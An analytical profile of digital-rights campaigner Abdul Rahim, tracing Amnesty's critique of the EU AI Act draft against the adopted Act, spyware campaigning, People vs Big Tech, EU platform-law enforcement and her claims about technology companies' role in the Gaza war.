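The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Abdul Rahim responded in *EUROPE*, an Amnesty International press statement that said the draft fell "far short" of what was needed. The draft banned police from using live facial recognition in public spaces, with exceptions, but left many other uses of the technology legal. Abdul Rahim warned that facial recognition was much less accurate for Black and Brown faces and could lead to wrongful arrests. Racism in policing was a separate problem, because officers could use even an accurate system disproportionately against the same communities.

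The statement also promoted Ban the Scan, an Amnesty campaign to ban governments and private companies from developing, selling, using or exporting facial recognition technology for identifying people. Such a ban would go much further than anything the Commission had proposed.

The table compares Abdul Rahim's points and the campaign's demand on exports with the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. "High-risk" systems are legal, but their makers and users must follow additional rules.

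| Point raised in April 2021 | AI Act as adopted | Position in December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police could use facial recognition on recorded footage | Legal but high-risk; Article 26 generally requires authorisation and forbids untargeted use | High-risk rules start in December 2027 | Ban refused, safeguards added |
| Police could use faces taken from social media without consent | Bans untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases | Ban applies | Largely met |
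| Private companies could use live facial recognition | The ban covers only law enforcement; other uses fall under data protection law and the high-risk rules | High-risk rules start in December 2027 | Refused |
| Police could use live facial recognition on people suspected of irregular entry or stay | Neither is on the list of offences that can justify live use, but the ban does not cover border control areas | Unchanged | Partly met |
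| Border authorities could use AI systems | Many uses are high-risk, not banned | High-risk rules start in December 2027 | Refused |
| Police could use software to predict crime | Bans predicting that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits | Ban applies | Partly met |
| The draft banned social scoring, which Abdul Rahim welcomed | Keeps a ban on scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | Ban applies | Met |
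| Companies could export facial recognition | No export ban | Unchanged | Refused |

The final EU AI Act was stricter than the Commission's draft in several ways. The draft proposed bans on manipulative techniques, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, certain kinds of social scoring and some live biometric identification by police, according to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a scholarly comparison of the two texts. *EU AI Act prohibited practices* (2025), a guide by the compliance company Modulos, lists eight bans in the adopted Act. Two of the additions, on scraping faces and on predicting crime from profiles alone, address problems that Abdul Rahim had raised.

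The ban on predictive policing has a large gap, however. Police may still use software to support an officer's assessment if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban also generally doesn't cover software that predicts where crime will happen without assessing particular people. Such software can still lead police to send more officers into neighbourhoods they already police heavily, so it may produce some of the discrimination that worried Abdul Rahim.

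Live facial recognition was the most contested point. Under *Article 5 prohibited AI practices*, which contains the Act's bans, police may use it to prevent a foreseeable terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, to search for missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction, and to find someone suspected of a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance.

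The European Parliament had wanted an unconditional ban on live use but gave way to member states in the final negotiations. In Amnesty International's statement *EU*, its AI adviser Mher Hakobyan called the result a "devastating" precedent and argued that no safeguards could prevent the harm, citing Amnesty's research in New York City, Hyderabad and the Occupied Palestinian Territories. That research is relevant to how authorities use the technology, but it cannot show that the AI Act's safeguards would fail, because none of those places had them. A better argument for a full ban is that police must install the cameras and software before they can use any of the exceptions, and a later government could then use the system more widely just by changing the rules.

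Hakobyan also criticised the lack of an export ban. A European company may sell a social scoring system abroad even though it would be illegal at home. The Act also restricts development and sales less than Ban the Scan wanted. Its prohibitions cover marketing a system, putting it into service or using it, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. For live facial recognition by police, the Act prohibits only the use.

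The EU has since weakened the safeguards in practice by postponing them. The rules for most stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The delay covers biometrics, law enforcement and border management, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The amending law took effect on 27 July, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. In several cases where Abdul Rahim asked for a ban, lawmakers chose safeguards that do not yet apply. Data protection law and national rules restrict these systems in the meantime. The amendment also banned AI tools that create sexual images of real people without consent, which the April 2021 statement did not cover.

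The successful demands can't be credited to Abdul Rahim or Amnesty alone. *Prohibited AI Practices* credits the EU's data protection bodies and groups including European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now and AlgorithmWatch with an important role. Amnesty belonged to a coalition that EDRi led. Abdul Rahim's statement came out as the legislative process was beginning, and many organisations made similar points over the nearly three years that followed.

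### Spyware and the end of the post

As director, Abdul Rahim also spoke for the Security Lab's work on spyware. In June 2023, before RightsCon, an annual digital rights conference held that year in Costa Rica, Abdul Rahim called for an immediate worldwide ban on "highly invasive spyware". Amnesty International's *Costa Rica* (2023) defines this as software whose functions nobody can limit and whose use nobody can independently audit. Amnesty's main example was Pegasus, which investigators had linked to attacks on activists, journalists and heads of state.

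Amnesty's demand was different for spyware that outsiders could limit and audit. It wanted governments to stop using this spyware until they had safeguards to prevent abuse. The distinction matters because a government might have a lawful reason to monitor a suspect's phone, but a court cannot check whether officers stayed within a warrant if the software leaves no reliable record. The presumption of denial in Amnesty's drone principles rested on similar reasoning.

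Amnesty welcomed President Biden's March 2023 executive order restricting the US government's use of commercial spyware. The order was much narrower than the ban Abdul Rahim wanted, because companies could still sell spyware to other governments.

The June statement is the last dated evidence that Abdul Rahim was director. Abdul Rahim left at some point after that, and Damini Satija took over, first as interim director. Satija had worked on data and AI policy for a British government advisory body before joining Amnesty to set up the Algorithmic Accountability Lab, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Damini Satija*. The lab investigates how governments use automated systems, particularly to decide who receives welfare benefits.

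Amnesty Tech had grown to 30 people, twice the size Baker recorded in 2020, according to ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Damini Satija*, an undated profile from Satija's time as interim director. Some of that growth may have come before or after Abdul Rahim's time as director. The programme now also works on children's and young people's rights online, and Amnesty International still lists a ban on facial recognition among its aims.

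## What has Abdul Rahim done since leaving Amnesty?

After Amnesty, Abdul Rahim led the People vs Big Tech network until August 2025, then began working on the role of technology companies in Israel's war in Gaza. At the network, she worked to get the European Union to enforce its laws on large platforms. The EU has since fined several American companies, despite threats from Washington, but has been slower to make them change how they operate. The main source for her views in this period is *Combat-Tested on the Palestine’ Population Technology Bargain* (2025), an interview by Simona Levi, founder of the Spanish digital rights group Xnet.

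### People vs Big Tech

In January 2025, People vs Big Tech had 123 member organisations. They included AI Forensics, which investigates platforms' algorithms, the campaign group Campact, and Foxglove. The network has since grown to more than 150 organisations, according to CPDP's *Ava Lee (moderator)*, a conference biography of its current head. It has three priorities:

- "Fix Our Feeds" is about recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts people see. The network wants platforms to make them safe by default and to give users real control.
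- "Stop Surveillance For Profit" calls for a ban on surveillance advertising, openness about all online advertisements and strict enforcement of privacy rights.
- "Break Open Big Tech" calls for tougher competition enforcement and for investment in technology that serves public goals.

The campaign against surveillance advertising continues the argument of *Surveillance Giants*. The network takes a firmer position on competition than Amnesty did in 2019, when Amnesty asked states only to consider structural reforms.

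The executive director's role is unclear because the network claims to have no leaders. People vs Big Tech's *Join the fight for a better digital future* describes the network as informal and asks members to contribute their own skills. Much of its published work therefore comes from members. AI Forensics, for example, investigated pro-Russian advertisements on Meta's platforms, and the European Commission cited that research when it opened proceedings against the company. Abdul Rahim told Levi that she had worked on holding companies accountable through EU law. She also spoke for the network in its newsletter, so the job probably combined coordination, lobbying and publicity.

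Abdul Rahim was still at Amnesty in June 2023 and was director of People vs Big Tech by mid-March 2025, so she could have started at any point in those 21 months. The network's best-known successes came before she became director. It takes credit for EU bans on targeting advertisements with sensitive data, such as race or religion, and on targeting them at children. Both bans are in the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022. That year, members also helped the Nobel Peace Prize winners Maria Ressa and Dmitry Muratov write a ten-point plan against disinformation.

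Two open letters from early 2025 are closer to Abdul Rahim's time at People vs Big Tech. In January, the network signed a letter, published by EDRi (2025), that urged the European Commission not to pause or weaken enforcement under American pressure. The signatories were organisations, so the letter does not show who at the network worked on it or whether Abdul Rahim had started. In March, the network joined the search company DuckDuckGo and others in calling for action against Google. This was apparently ARTICLE 19's *Open Letter to the European Commission on Google’s Non-Compliance with the DMA* (2025), which came from rival search engines and browsers, consumer bodies and civil-society groups. Abdul Rahim had probably started by then.

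Abdul Rahim's account to Levi is the source for her August 2025 departure. Her successor was Ava Lee, who had spent five years at Global Witness, a member of the network, building a team that investigated technology companies. That team found that Meta's software for showing job advertisements discriminated between women and men. People vs Big Tech's undated announcement, *People vs. BigTech’s new Executive Director*, welcomes Lee but does not mention Abdul Rahim or explain the change. Under Lee, the network has kept its three priorities. It has also opposed changes to the EU's digital rules and called for a moratorium on new large data centres.

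### Would the EU enforce its own laws?

The Digital Services Act sets duties for online platforms on illegal content, transparency and systemic risks. The largest platforms must identify the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. If the Commission suspects a breach, it opens formal proceedings and may issue preliminary findings. The company can then read the Commission's file and reply in writing. The Commission can decide that the company broke the law only after this step, and can then fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

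The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is about competition. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach customers. A gatekeeper must not favour its own products over rivals' products, and must make some of its services work with theirs.

Abdul Rahim told Levi that these laws gave Europe the world's most powerful means of restraining large technology companies. She doubted whether the EU would use them in the face of heavy lobbying and diplomatic pressure from Washington, since the rules threatened the business models of Google, Meta and Apple. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said publicly that he would work with President Trump against EU rules, according to EDRi, and press reports had suggested that the Commission might pause its investigations. AlgorithmWatch's *Over 40 NGOs call for a firm stance against US threats* (2025) reports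 that by September 2025 the US government was threatening sanctions unless the EU weakened its digital laws.

The main fines since early 2025 are these:

| Date | Company | Law | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, by autumn | Apple | DMA | €500 million |
| 2025, by autumn | Meta | DMA | €200 million |
| September 2025 | Google | General competition law | €2.95 billion |
| December 2025 | X | DSA | €120 million |
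| May 2026 | Temu | DSA | €200 million |
| July 2026 | Google | DMA | €890 million |

Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) reported the fines on Apple and Meta, so the EU was already penalising American companies when Abdul Rahim gave the interview. Jahangir's *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (2026) reported that the fine on Temu was the largest under the DSA at the time. But Temu is a Chinese shopping platform, so that case is little evidence of resistance to Washington.

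The July 2026 decision against Google is a much better test. The Commission found that Google had favoured its own services in search results and restricted app developers. It issued the fine while Washington was preparing new tariffs, according to Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026). The US trade representative responded that the fine created uncertainty for the EU-US trade deal. Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs and a possible trade investigation, according to Gulf News' *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine* (2026). The EU did not back down, at least on that occasion. The decision came 16 months after the open letter on Google.

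Fines may not change much, however. People vs Big Tech estimates that Google earns €288 million a day in the EU. By that estimate, the July fine equals about three days' revenue and the competition fine about ten.

The competition case concerned Google's advertising technology. When the Commission fined Google, it indicated that the company would probably have to sell part of that business. A year later Google had sold nothing and was appealing. In a September 2026 press release, People vs Big Tech blamed the delay on fear of Trump. That is plausible, but a forced sale is a far more drastic step than a fine, and the Commission might have moved slowly without any American pressure. The day before the July fine, European entrepreneurs, investors and organisations that had supported the DMA also complained about enforcement, writing in *Finish the job. Enforce the Digital Markets Act* (2026)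 that the promise to enforce it was "still largely unkept".

Under the DSA, the Commission has started to question how platforms design their feeds, which is the aim of "Fix Our Feeds". Sarah K reviewed the cases in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that also signed the January 2025 letter. The Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok, Facebook and Instagram covered infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. In November 2026 the EU told TikTok to change its main feed, according to *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (Euronews, 2026).

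Enforcement is slow. On 3 December 2026, the Commission issued a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, which had been displayed billions of times in the EU and sometimes used AI-generated or altered material to impersonate public figures (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The proceedings had begun more than two and a half years earlier, in April 2024, and Meta can still contest the finding. Such delays make Abdul Rahim's test hard to apply, because a long investigation may reflect political caution or simply a complicated case.

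Abdul Rahim also called Palestine a "litmus test" for the DSA because, in her view, Meta systematically censored Palestinian content. None of the cases above deals with that; they concern scams, children, illegal products, transparency and addictive design. Stronger enforcement could make wrongful removals more common if platforms deleted lawful posts to be safe, although the DSA also requires them to explain removals and let users appeal.

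### Technology companies and the war in Gaza

Abdul Rahim began speaking publicly about Gaza while she was still director. In *The People vs Genocide*, a People vs Big Tech newsletter from around March 2025, she said that pro-Palestinian voices had flourished on TikTok and reached many young people, in "stark contrast" to Meta's platforms. She thought some people saw this as a threat to the dominant narrative. This difference alone does not prove censorship, because the platforms' users and recommender systems also differ.

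The newsletter included other evidence about Meta. Saima Akhter, a data analyst the company had fired, described how it deleted her condolences to a colleague who had lost relatives in Gaza. The deletion was on an internal staff platform, so it is better evidence of how Meta treated employees than of how it moderated Facebook. The campaign group Ekō found 98 Facebook advertisements raising money for Israeli military equipment, some apparently from soldiers in Gaza. Meta did not respond to the newsletter's request for comment.

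By October 2025, Gaza was the focus of Abdul Rahim's work. Xnet introduced her as a "Palestinian tech justice activist", and she described her subject as the role of large technology companies in "the Gaza genocide". A UN commission of inquiry had concluded the previous month that Israel had committed genocide, which Israel denies. Abdul Rahim did not name an employer. Levi shared her view of the war and did not challenge her answers. The interview also cites no documents, so it is better evidence of her views than of events.

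Her most serious claims are about Lavender and The Gospel, two AI systems that she said Israeli military intelligence had used to find people or places to attack. She said the systems search intercepted communications, earlier intelligence and social media for suspicious words or patterns, and score people on how likely they are to be involved with militant groups. The Israeli military has denied that such systems choose its targets and describes them as tools for analysts.

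Even by Abdul Rahim's account, these systems are not autonomous weapons, because they suggest targets but do not carry out attacks. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons might therefore not apply to them. They would still fall short of meaningful human control, in the sense used in her 2019 chapter, if officers merely approved what the software proposed. Whether they did depends on how thoroughly officers checked each suggestion, which Abdul Rahim did not discuss with Levi.

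She also said that Israel tracked civilians through their phones' location data and used it to direct strikes. This claim goes well beyond her 2020 suggestion about app data because it describes actual use in a war, so it needs much stronger evidence. She gave no example of such a strike.

Abdul Rahim said that Israel used facial recognition systems called Red Wolf and Blue Wolf to monitor Palestinians in the West Bank and East Jerusalem, and that this often restricted their movement and led to detentions. She was familiar with the subject because Amnesty had researched facial recognition in the Occupied Palestinian Territories. Maen Hammad, an Ekō campaigner in the West Bank, said in the newsletter that to visit Jerusalem he needed a permit from a military office that held his fingerprints and retina scans. He also said the office's records were connected to thousands of cameras, though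 he was less well placed to know this.

Abdul Rahim then turned to cloud computing, in which a company stores and processes customers' data on its own machines. She said that Microsoft's Azure service had helped Israel process intercepted communications. Microsoft had recently cut off Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, from some storage and AI services after reports that the unit was using them for indiscriminate surveillance. In her view, this use clearly broke Microsoft's terms of service. By her description, the withdrawal covered only that unit and certain services.

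She added that Amazon had "reportedly" filled the gap. This is her weakest claim about the companies, because she was repeating a report she did not identify and gave no details of a contract or transfer.

Abdul Rahim also said that all the major technology companies had provided critical infrastructure, services or support to the Israeli military, naming Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. That description covers very different kinds of involvement. Google and Amazon, for example, have had a $1.2 billion contract with the Israeli government, known as Project Nimbus, since 2021. Such a contract shows that the companies do business with the state, but not that they helped to select targets. The distinction matters for legal responsibility. Companies are subject to different rules from the governments in *Deadly Assistance*, but an argument against them would also have to establish what each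 one supplied and what it knew.

Abdul Rahim argued that Israeli companies test surveillance tools and weapons on Palestinians and then sell them to European police forces and border authorities. She warned that this could turn the EU's digital laws into "empty shells". She did not name a product or a buyer, so the scale of the trade is unclear. The AI Act applies to imported systems, but it exempts those used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and its rules for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect.

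Abdul Rahim was due to speak at the opening session of Xnet's conference in Barcelona on 28 October 2025. No later post, article or talk by her is known.
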